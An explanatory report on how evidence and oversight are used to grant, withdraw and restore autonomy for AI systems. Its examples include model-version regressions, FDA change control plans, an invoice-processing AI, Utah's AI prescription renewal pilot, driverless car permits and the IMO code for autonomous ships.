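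A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in successive versions of small open language models. On one set of 164 programming tasks, the old versions solved between 43 and 125, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved, or at least 8 percent of them. Retesting only the old model's hardest cases would have missed many of these flips. Negative flips may be less common in larger models.

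Sheng and Lu also looked for a signal that could predict flips, so that the system could send risky cases to the old version. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often on harder mathematics and code, so no signal was best everywhere. A company could keep the old version as a backup for doubtful cases, but it would still need to test the update.

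Old results don't carry over to a new version, but old cases can still be used to test it. If a company has 3,000 past invoices with verified answers, it can run the new version on all of them in an afternoon. If the number of errors falls from 30 to 24, the new version may have fixed 20 errors and made 14 new ones. Somebody should look at all 14, since one could be a payment that the bank can't recall. The test is worthless if the developer trained the new version on the same invoices. It is also weaker for a vehicle, because the vehicle's choices change what happens next.

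### The two-city, two-version result

If a developer has good reasons to think an update is an improvement, the old version's record seems worth using. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to this case. Version A of a driverless car has driven n_A miles without a death, and the assessor wants to know how many miles, n_B, version B must drive. The same mathematics applies to a single car that moves from city A to city B.

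The assessor states a confidence θ that A meets the engineering goal ε, and a confidence φ that B is no worse than A. The worst prior that fits these beliefs has three parts:

| Possibility | Prior weight | Effect of A's clean miles |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions only just meet the goal | θ + φ − 1 | Hardly any |
| Both are just worse than the required limit b | 1 − θ | Make it less likely |
| A is almost perfect, but B is just worse than b | 1 − φ | None |

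If we treat an almost perfect A as perfect, the worst-case confidence that B meets the limit is G/(G + S + D), where

G = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(n_A + n_B)

S = (1 − θ)(1 − b)^(n_A + n_B)

D = (1 − φ)(1 − b)^(n_B).

In the earlier example, θ was 0.9 and A needed 69 million miles to give 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Once A has driven them, B needs:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
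|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, B needs more than twice as much testing as A did with no record at all, even though B is probably at least as safe as A and inherits its 69 million clean miles. This is because of the prior weights. The assessor started with 90 percent confidence that A met the goal. For B, the assessor has stated only 80 percent confidence that it is no worse than A, which guarantees a starting confidence of just 0.9 + 0.8 − 1, or 70 percent, that B meets the goal. From there, B would need about 194 million miles without A's record, so the record does help a little.

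Zhao and colleagues say that ignoring A and assessing B from scratch may be unwise because it throws away knowledge, although comparing the result with a calculation that uses A's record can be informative. Starting from scratch would also require separate grounds for 90 percent confidence in B. A developer might have them if most of that confidence came from a simple safety layer that the update doesn't change, like the scanner and brake on the warehouse vehicle. But Zhao and colleagues note that a changed AI can make different mistakes for the safety layer to catch. For example, if the new version cuts corners more sharply, the brake's record on straight aisles is less relevant.

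A very long clean record for A eventually increases the testing B needs. With φ at 99 percent, about 93 million clean miles by A would be enough for B to need none of its own, but beyond roughly 14 billion, B would need testing again. A record that long is more likely if A is almost perfect than if it only meets the goal, and in the worst case B isn't almost perfect too.

### Reusing a record after a change of surroundings

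A newer framework adds the missing belief about the second setting. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city through spring and summer. The car itself doesn't change. Their example has these inputs:

- The engineering goal is one failure in 10,000 scenarios, and the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car meets it in each half of the year.
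- The required limit is one failure in 1,000 scenarios.
- The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. This rests on data showing that 9 percent of summer scenarios are adverse, compared with 14 percent in winter.

After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported worst-case confidence that the car meets the limit in summer is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. In this calculation, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

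Confidence levels off no matter how long the winter record gets. Clean winter driving makes it less likely that the car is dangerous all year round, but it can't rule out that the car is safe in winter and dangerous in summer. The assessor's 10 percent doubt allows for that possibility, and only summer driving can reduce this doubt.

The figures may be too high. The paper omits its proof, and the stated beliefs also fit a prior that gives only 0.827 without the winter record and 0.847 with it. This prior puts 70 percent on a car that just meets the goal all year and 10 percent on each of three others: one just over the limit all year, one that is perfect in winter but just over the limit in summer, and one that meets the goal in summer but is so dangerous in winter that the clean record rules it out. The levelling-off doesn't depend on which figures are right.

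The framework helps most when conditions become easier. It is less useful to the warehouse owner whose record runs from May to September, because few people would be 90 percent confident that a loading bay is no more dangerous when it is icy. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Change plans agreed in advance

Someone also has to decide which updates need an outside review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally reviewed a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Many changes require a new submission, which discourages manufacturers from improving their AI. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, which sets out planned changes, together with the device.

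FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a public briefing on these plans, describes three parts:

1. **Description of modifications:** what the manufacturer intends to change, within stated limits.
2. **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, and what results the new version must achieve.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together.

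In FDA's example, an AI highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. The plan allows retraining to make the AI faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. A version that is 20 percent faster and equally accurate can go straight to hospitals. The manufacturer has to apply again to use the AI with a different dose of the drug, because the plan doesn't cover that change. All changes must stay within the device's intended use. If the manufacturer makes a significant change to the device that the plan doesn't cover, it needs a new authorisation for the plan as well.

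A good plan also protects what the update wasn't meant to affect. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), recommends retesting the device against any requirements that the change might affect indirectly. It also calls for a mechanism that stops the release if the new version doesn't meet its criteria. FDA wants manufacturers to compare each version with the original device. If each version were compared only with the previous one, a product could lose five percentage points of accuracy over five updates because each one-point loss looked acceptable.

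*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, an AI that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The new version had to meet the same overall accuracy targets as the original, using test patients who were not in the training data. The manufacturer also compared the new version with the previous one in subgroups of patients to check that none did worse.

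FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025. The companion guidance for all devices, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (FDA, 2024), was still a draft in May 2026. Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4 percent, had one.

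The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider defined at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would also introduce change plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* argues that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee their changes when they apply. Covering only foreseen changes limits the plans' usefulness, but it also makes them safe, because a plan loose enough to cover unforeseen changes would let the manufacturer approve its own updates.

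Generative AI is the hardest case, because its open-ended text is difficult to test against a fixed accuracy target. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no sign that FDA had authorised any generative AI device. In August, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices, including how to monitor them after release.

### Noticing a gradual decline

A change plan covers deliberate changes, but performance can also drift while the software stays the same, as patients, suppliers or floors change. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, notes that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual decline because no single event is reportable.

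The invoice company can watch for drift with a control chart, a running plot of errors with an alarm level fixed in advance. It already has experts check 60 randomly chosen invoices a day, or 300 in a five-day week. If the AI's normal rate for errors of all kinds is 1 percent, they will find three a week on average. Sometimes they will find six by chance, so the alarm level has to be higher than that. The binomial distribution gives the consequences of each choice:

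| Errors in a week that trigger the alarm | False alarms at the normal 1% rate | Chance of an alarm each week if the rate doubles | Average delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One in about 31 weeks | 39% | 2.5 weeks |
| 8 | One in about 87 weeks | 25% | 3.9 weeks |
| 9 | One in about 278 weeks | 15% | 6.6 weeks |

At 3,000 invoices a day, a doubled error rate adds about 150 wrong invoices a week. With the alarm set at eight, nearly 600 of these would get through before it sounded. Checking 600 invoices a week and setting the alarm at 13 cuts the delay to about 2.4 weeks and makes false alarms slightly rarer, but costs another $15,000 a week. The company could also use a cumulative-sum chart, which reveals a small, lasting rise sooner because it carries part of each week's excess over to the next.

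Neither chart works for rare but serious errors. If one invoice in 10,000 leads to an irrecoverable payment, the weekly sample will include one about every 33 weeks, and a doubling of that rate would take years to detect. For such errors, the company needs signals that don't depend on counting them. For example, a jump in the share of invoices from new suppliers can prompt a check before any money is lost, though it doesn't prove that the AI is doing worse.

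### Taking autonomy away

The company should decide in advance which signals reduce the AI's autonomy, and by how much:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One irrecoverable payment to the wrong account | A person releases all payments of that kind |
| Eight errors in the weekly sample | A person approves every payment in the affected categories |
| A surge of unfamiliar invoices | The AI escalates them until experts have checked a sample |
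| A software version or setting that nobody has tested | The payment system goes back to the last tested version |
| The log stops recording, or the weekly checks lapse | The AI prepares payments but can't release them |
| Clerks catch far fewer planted errors than before | The company pays fewer invoices a day and adds reviewers |

The last signal needs a different response because sending more invoices to clerks who are missing errors would make matters worse. Going back to an earlier version helps if an update caused the trouble, but not if the invoices have changed, because the old version's record doesn't cover the new ones either.

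Software can apply most of these rules automatically. A false alarm leads to some extra reviewing, while a week's delay in responding to a real one means another 150 wrong invoices. Automatic rules also prevent a manager who has promised that the AI will save money from waiting for one more week of data.

Granting more autonomy requires human judgment. A counter can show that the AI made few errors, but somebody has to judge whether the weeks it covered were typical and whether the checks were sound. An automatic rule would also give a poor system a new chance to qualify every week, so it could eventually pass by luck.

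One strong objection to automatic withdrawal is that it can overwhelm the people who take over. This happened during San Francisco's power cut, when many machines sent requests for help at once. Similarly, no small team can suddenly review 15,000 invoices a week. The company should therefore withdraw autonomy in steps the staff can handle, such as one category at a time, and hold payments that aren't urgent. For a vehicle, the system should normally reduce autonomy between tasks and leave emergencies to the fallback.

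### Giving it back

Suppose the AI regains its autonomy as soon as the weekly count drops below eight. If its true error rate is still 2 percent, that will happen the next week about three times in four. The AI would soon lose its autonomy again, and staff would stop taking the alarm seriously. As with the vehicle's brake, the test for restoring autonomy has to be harder to meet than a weekly count low enough to stop the alarm.

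For example, the company could require 1,500 new cases with no more than 20 errors. An AI that still has a 2 percent error rate would pass this test about 3 percent of the time, and one that has returned to 1 percent would pass about 92 percent of the time. The company can gather this evidence quickly by running the AI in shadow mode while clerks decide every case in the affected category.

Numbers alone aren't enough, because a cause that nobody understands can return. Before the AI acts alone again, the company should have:

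- an explanation of what went wrong, tested by reproducing the errors
- a repair, or a rule that keeps the AI away from the cases that caused them
- a full retest on old cases if anyone changed the model, to look for negative flips
- fresh cases from current conditions, including enough of the kind that caused the trouble
- proof that the alarm, the log and the reviewers are working
- a named person's written decision, with a lower limit on payments for the first few weeks.

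If investigators find no cause, the alarm may have been false, since about one week in 87 will trigger an alarm by chance. The company can then rely on the fresh cases, but should check more invoices than usual for a while. If the same problem returns after a repair, the first explanation was probably wrong, and another 1,500 good cases shouldn't be enough to restore the AI's autonomy.

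## How have AI prescribing, driverless cars and autonomous ships been given more autonomy?

The invoice company can choose its own conditions for giving an AI more autonomy, because most of the money at risk is its own. When mistakes could harm patients, pedestrians or sailors, public authorities usually help set the conditions. Utah has done so for an AI that renews prescriptions, American states for driverless cars, and a United Nations agency for autonomous ships.

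### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI to renew prescriptions in Utah, a task that the law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The AI covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

The contract, which the state publishes as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes how a renewal works:

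1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription with Surescripts, a national prescription network. If Surescripts has a newer one with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
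4. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

Prescription renewals are a fairly cautious place to start because the patient has already taken the drug and another professional once judged it suitable. But a drug that was safe last year can become dangerous if the patient's kidneys fail or a specialist adds a second medicine. Patients who keep renewing without a proper assessment may also stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

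Most of Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from a task other than renewing prescriptions. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of cases and its leading diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Urgent care deals with new complaints, while the main danger in a renewal is missing a change in a patient who feels well, so the study provides little evidence about how safely the AI renews prescriptions.

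### The three phases

The contract reduces physician review in three steps:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

For the first step, the contract as signed requires only 250 patients in total, and Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure in patients. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* instead describes the step as the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, as did a state spokesperson speaking to MedPage Today (2026). The state may have adopted this stricter rule later, since the director of its AI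 office can amend the safety protocol in writing.

The difference matters most for the riskier drugs. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding. If blood thinners make up 4 percent of requests, about ten of 250 patients will take them. Even if all ten decisions are correct, the error rate could still be as high as 25 percent by the zero-failure bound. Requiring 250 prescriptions per class, again with no errors, would lower that limit to 1.2 percent. The drug list has at least nine classes, so physicians would have to check at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class had left phase one.

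The second disagreement, over how many cases are checked in phase two, is easier to settle. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10 percent, but sampling doesn't start until phase three. In phase two, the contract requires physicians to review every case, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also describes a physician review soon after each prescription.

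Phase one is control and phase two is oversight, in the terms used for the warehouse vehicle. A physician who finds a mistake in phase two can phone the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug. The speed of the review is therefore very important, but the contract sets no deadline for it.

The contract requires Doctronic to measure the share of requests the AI approves in phase one, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. But it sets no pass mark for these measures and doesn't specify how many serious errors would stop the pilot. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before phase two begins, so somebody will have to decide what counts as consistent after seeing the results.

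### The first results

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. This table shows what the percentages would mean for 250 requests:

| Result | Share | Out of 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% | 180 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| The first or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
| The AI escalated the case | 28% | 70 |
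| The physician found the escalation overly cautious | 31% of those | 22 |

The figure of 250 is only an illustration. Fierce Healthcare calls the real sample small but does not give its size. It probably covers no more than 250 patients, because the pilot was still in phase one about seven months after it began. Some patients renewed two or three prescriptions, so the sample may include more renewals than patients. If there were 180 recommendations, the 3 percent that neither physician accepted could reflect a true rate of about 1 to 6 percent.

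Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. When the first physician didn't agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually considered the extra information unnecessary.

The 97 percent figure is therefore not an accuracy rate. A second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had rejected, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If each physician asked for more information in a random 9 percent of cases, a second review of those cases would raise the approval rate from 91 to more than 99 percent without any change in the AI. Doctronic could make the comparison fairer by also sending a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician.

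State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a more useful comparison, in which reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. Physicians often differ about a renewal, so it would be unreasonable to expect an AI to match all of them. But the reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If it never asked about dizziness, two physicians could agree with it and with each other, and all three could miss the same problem.

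An independent health record could expose such gaps. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) discussed whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing records, and the slides later listed better record requirements among the pilot's improvements. The state also removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation, which had not been planned when Stanford Law School described the pilot in March.

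The physicians considered 31 percent of escalations overly cautious, and Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who now wait unnecessarily for a physician, which happens with about 9 percent of all requests. But the tuned system would approve cases that the tested one escalated, and the phase one record provides very little evidence of how well it would handle them. The contract provides for regular updates without requiring the count of 250 patients to start again.

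### What 250 patients can show

Suppose that each patient makes one request and reviewers notice every serious error. The chance of seeing no serious error at all is then:

| True rate of serious errors | In 250 patients | In all 1,250 patients of phases one and two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 200 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

Phase one can reveal whether a system is often dangerous, whether it has practical faults such as misreading labels, and whether it escalates too often to save any time. Even if no serious errors occur, phase one can't show that they are rarer than about one in 84. If none occur across all 1,250 patients, that limit falls to about one in 420. At that rate, an AI handling 100,000 renewals a year could still make up to about 240 serious errors annually.

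So the first phase can justify moving to the second, where physicians still review everything, but it can't justify the reduced review of the third. Even the combined record would leave rarely prescribed drugs and uncommon kinds of patients largely untested. The people who choose an online chatbot may also be younger or healthier than those who would use it later.

The reports so far are reassuring within these limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians no higher than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

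### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. The board had learned of it only after the system went live. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment of side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians raised a similar concern about an AI approving renewals without a physician's review at the time.

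The state declined the next day, because physicians were already reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It offered to share data with the board and promised to involve board members more in future. It also pointed out that it could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic failed to meet safety benchmarks.

The state's reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension in phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to what follows, because the safeguard the reply relies on disappears in phase two. The board's complaint about timing also matters in practice, because medical practitioners might have insisted on separate tests for blood thinners, or on pass marks, before the state signed.

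Relations between the board and the AI office then improved. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show members discussing a working group with the AI office in June, though one said the debate had started with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The office has since set up a joint group with the board.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission. About a month later, the pilot was still in phase one.

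By October the state was expanding the programme. Three new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, lists Doctronic alongside pilots by Legion, Nolla and August. The new work ranges from acne care to physical therapy after childbirth, and this time the launch includes outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state also signed contracts with two large hospital groups, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test tools and report back (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*).

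Doctronic's contract dates from late October 2025, lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to another 12. If it takes more than seven months to recruit 250 patients, recruiting the next 1,000 at the same pace would take more than two years. Unless many more people use the service, the contract will end before phase two does, even with the full extension.

### California's permits for driverless cars

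In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive without a person, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

| Permission | Agency | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | Test on public roads with a trained person ready to take over |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel, using a communication link to remote staff |
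| Deployment | DMV | Operate on public roads beyond testing |
| Pilot service, with or without a driver | Public Utilities Commission | Carry members of the public without charging them |
| Deployed service, with or without a driver | Public Utilities Commission | Charge fares |

A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service therefore needs approval from both agencies. Before driverless testing, it has to explain to the police and fire services how to deal with its cars. Before it can charge for driverless rides, it needs a passenger safety plan that covers situations such as a passenger being ill or feeling threatened.

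The DMV's original rules set no minimum mileage. In April 2025 it proposed a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for a car, and 500,000 for a heavy lorry. A minimum stops a company from applying after a few weeks of easy driving, but 50,000 miles is a very weak test of safety. Showing that a car has no more reported crashes than human drivers takes about 1.6 million miles without a crash, which is 32 times the proposed minimum for a car. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have about a 39 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash.

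The mileage is more useful as a minimum to reach before examining other evidence. In 50,000 miles, a car should meet plenty of roadworks, cyclists and double-parked vans. An examiner could learn much more from how it handled them, and from simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, than from the absence of crashes.

### How Waymo, Nuro and Tesla removed the driver

**Waymo's** move to driverless service took the longest. It began testing cars without anyone at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017 and opened driverless rides there to the public in 2020. For years it ran cars with and without operators at the same time, and in the Phoenix data discussed earlier, cars with an operator drove about 99 percent of the miles. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

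Waymo usually repeats a shortened version of this sequence in a new city. Trained operators drive with the system first, then employees take driverless rides, and finally the public can use the service. Waymo can reuse its record from Phoenix as evidence for the driving software in general, and the local tests check for anything in the new city that the record doesn't cover.

Waymo publishes the release criteria described earlier, but not the results a new version needs to pass. Outsiders can check its crash record more easily. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries (95 percent interval of 39 to 99 percent) and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the total had grown to 127 million miles, with 91 percent fewer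 serious-injury crashes than the human estimate.

The first interval is wide because there were few serious crashes to count, but even its lower end is a substantial improvement. The evidence about deaths was much weaker, because the fleet had covered 127 million miles, less than half of the 275 million that RAND's calculation requires without a death. Waymo wrote the comparison itself, and human crash rates are uncertain because many people never report minor crashes. However, companies must also report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check whether any are missing from Waymo's analysis.

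**Nuro** moved faster with its new robotaxi, a Lucid car fitted with Nuro's driving system for a service with Uber. Nuro started supervised road tests in December 2025, received a permit in May 2026 and began driverless tests that November.

California had allowed Nuro to run small driverless delivery vehicles in 2020, but they had a top speed of 25 miles an hour and carried groceries instead of people. A car needs about four times the braking distance at twice the speed, and a hard stop that wouldn't damage groceries can hurt a passenger. The delivery vehicles' record is therefore better evidence about Nuro's engineering and safety procedures than about how often the new car will crash.

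In Texas, **Tesla** didn't have to go through California's stages. It opened its Austin service in June 2025 to invited passengers, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. For some trips, Tesla later moved the employee to the driver's seat. In January 2026 it began offering rides without an employee in the car, at first in only a few vehicles while most of the fleet was still supervised.

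Starting with a few vehicles limits the harm if the system is worse than expected, and the supervised cars can continue to collect evidence. But Tesla started the service without publishing release criteria comparable to Waymo's. It also had the crash descriptions in its early reports to NHTSA withheld as confidential, so outsiders could count the crashes but couldn't tell whether the car had caused them or been hit while standing still.

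The law also shaped how Tesla operated. In 2025 it offered rides in the San Francisco area with a human driver at the wheel, because it had no permit to operate there without one. Texas passed a law that year requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless services, but the authorisation relies largely on the company's own statement that its vehicles meet the legal requirements. The fact that Tesla ran driverless cars in Austin but not in San Francisco was therefore not evidence that the technology was safer in Austin.

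### What remote staff do

Driverless car services still use remote staff. These staff usually answer questions, such as whether a car may pass a lorry blocking its lane, while the car's software continues to drive and decides how to carry out the advice. Waymo works this way. In remote driving, a person instead steers and brakes through a video link. Tesla has advertised for engineers to build equipment for controlling its vehicles remotely.

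Neither arrangement is a good way to stop a car in an emergency. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels more than 3 metres during a 0.3-second delay in the video link, before the remote person has reacted. The link can also fail. So the car has to avoid a collision and reach a safe state by itself, and remote staff can then help with the less urgent decision about what to do next.

The number of requests for help is a useful measure to include in a gate. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 miles in a week and asks for help once every 50 miles. People are then involved in 2,000 decisions, so a perfect crash record is partly due to the staff. If the company later cuts the requests to one every 500 miles, the cars will make 1,800 more of those decisions themselves. That is an increase in autonomy, even though nobody was in the driver's seat before or after. San Francisco's power cut showed that the staff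 can also become a bottleneck, so a larger fleet needs new evidence that they can handle the requests.

### The code for autonomous ships

A ship gives people more time to step in than a car does. At 12 knots it takes five minutes to cover a nautical mile, which is often long enough for someone ashore to look at the radar and choose another course. But a ship can be days from the nearest engineer, and its connection to shore may depend on a satellite.

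The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, has written a voluntary code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026, covers cargo ships and adds to the existing safety rules. It sets goals and describes what a ship's systems must be able to do, but lets designers choose the technology. A ship can switch between modes of operation during a voyage, such as autonomous control in open water and a crew on the bridge in port.

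A ship's designers first define an operational envelope, the maritime equivalent of an operational design domain. It covers things such as the weather, the traffic, the route and how much of the work people must do. When the ship can no longer stay within the envelope, it must enter a fallback state that the designers have prepared.

No single fallback state works everywhere. A ship in shallow water may be able to anchor, while one in a busy channel may be safer moving slowly until it has room. Cutting the engine, which works for a warehouse vehicle, could leave a ship drifting towards rocks. A ship that loses contact can't depend on someone ashore to choose the right response.

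The code keeps a human master responsible for the ship in every mode. The master may be aboard or in a remote operations centre, but must have the means to intervene. The code is clearer about who is in charge than about whether that person will intervene successfully. A master who has watched a screen for six uneventful hours faces the same problems of attention and situation awareness as the operators in the previous examples, so even a working override has to be tested with the people who will use it.

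### Building experience before binding rules

IMO plans to learn from the voluntary code before it makes rules compulsory. Its timetable has four steps:

1. Develop a framework for an experience-building phase, starting in December 2026.
2. Collect experience from governments and operators that apply the code.
3. Start work on a compulsory version in 2028, and adopt it by July 2030.
4. Bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

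In the meantime, a ship's flag state, the country that registers it, decides whether to approve it, so trials can go ahead without international agreement on every detail. Norway's electric container ship *Yara Birkeland*, for example, entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board while its operators worked towards autonomous voyages.

This order is sensible, because rules written before anyone has operated many such ships would be based largely on guesses. But the phase will produce good evidence only if participants report their failures consistently. A government that wants to attract the industry, or a company that wants to sell its system, has little reason to report an embarrassing near miss voluntarily.

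The number of ships will also limit what IMO can learn from accidents. If 20 ships operate from July 2026 to July 2030, they will accumulate 80 ship-years. Even if they had no serious accidents, the zero-failure bound would still allow for one every 27 ship-years. IMO would learn much more by counting how often each ship left its operational envelope, entered a fallback state, lost contact with the shore or needed a person to override it. It would also need the hours spent in each mode, because 100 overrides in 1,000 hours is a much higher rate than 100 in 100,000.

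### Who sets the gate and who checks the evidence?

| | Who sets the gate | Who checks the data | Is the gate a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah prescriptions | The state and Doctronic, in a contract | Doctronic's physicians at first; the state has added an outside evaluator | It counts patients, with no pass mark for safety |
| Driverless cars in California | Two state agencies, plus each company's own release criteria | The companies, with reports to regulators | The DMV proposed a minimum mileage; Waymo's safety targets are private |
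| Tesla in Austin | Mostly Tesla, within Texas law | Mostly Tesla, with crash reports to NHTSA | Tesla published none when it started |
| Autonomous ships | The flag state, guided by IMO's code | The flag state; IMO will gather experience | No, the code sets goals |

Utah has the clearest numbers, but they measure how long physicians keep reviewing, not how well the AI performs. Waymo measures performance in much more detail, but outsiders don't know what result would keep a new version off the road. Neither has a public approval standard as complete as the one for twin-engine aircraft, which requires a minimum amount of experience, a maximum failure rate and an investigation of each failure.

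Regulators may have good reasons not to set a pass mark yet. One chosen with little data could be far too easy or impossible to meet, and companies might improve their scores without improving safety. For example, Doctronic could raise its agreement rate by escalating every difficult case. But a regulator can avoid much of this by setting separate limits for serious errors and unnecessary escalations, and revising them for the next phase before anyone sees that phase's results.

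Independent checking is easier to introduce than a good numerical measure. Utah's evaluator could use patients' full records to review a random sample of cases, including renewals on which Doctronic's physicians and the AI agreed. California could ask for a similar sample of requests to remote staff, and a flag state could replay a ship's sensor recordings from ordinary voyages as well as from reported incidents. Each sample has to come from the complete log, because a company that chooses which cases to send can leave out errors that nobody else has noticed.

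## How much independence should a new software agent get?

Prescription renewals, taxi rides and sea voyages each have a clear beginning and end, so people can count them and calculate what share went wrong. A software agent's work is harder to count. An agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or making payments. Suppose the invoice company replaces its AI, which decided one invoice at a time, with an agent and tells it to sort out the overdue accounts. The agent might search the records, correct two of them, write to eleven suppliers and pay one. A different series of actions might have been just as good, so there is no single right answer to compare the agent's work with.

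Errors also accumulate over a long task. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, a task with 200 actions has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. Some of the actions can't be undone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 200-action task would include one or two irreversible actions.

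The model inside the agent also changes often. Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, with each major release. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers Astra's successor, on 17 November. An agent that finished 20 tasks every working day on GPT-6 Astra would have completed about 1,060 before the successor arrived. Even with no failures, that record would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 350, and it wouldn't carry over to the new model.

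### Granting autonomy one skill at a time

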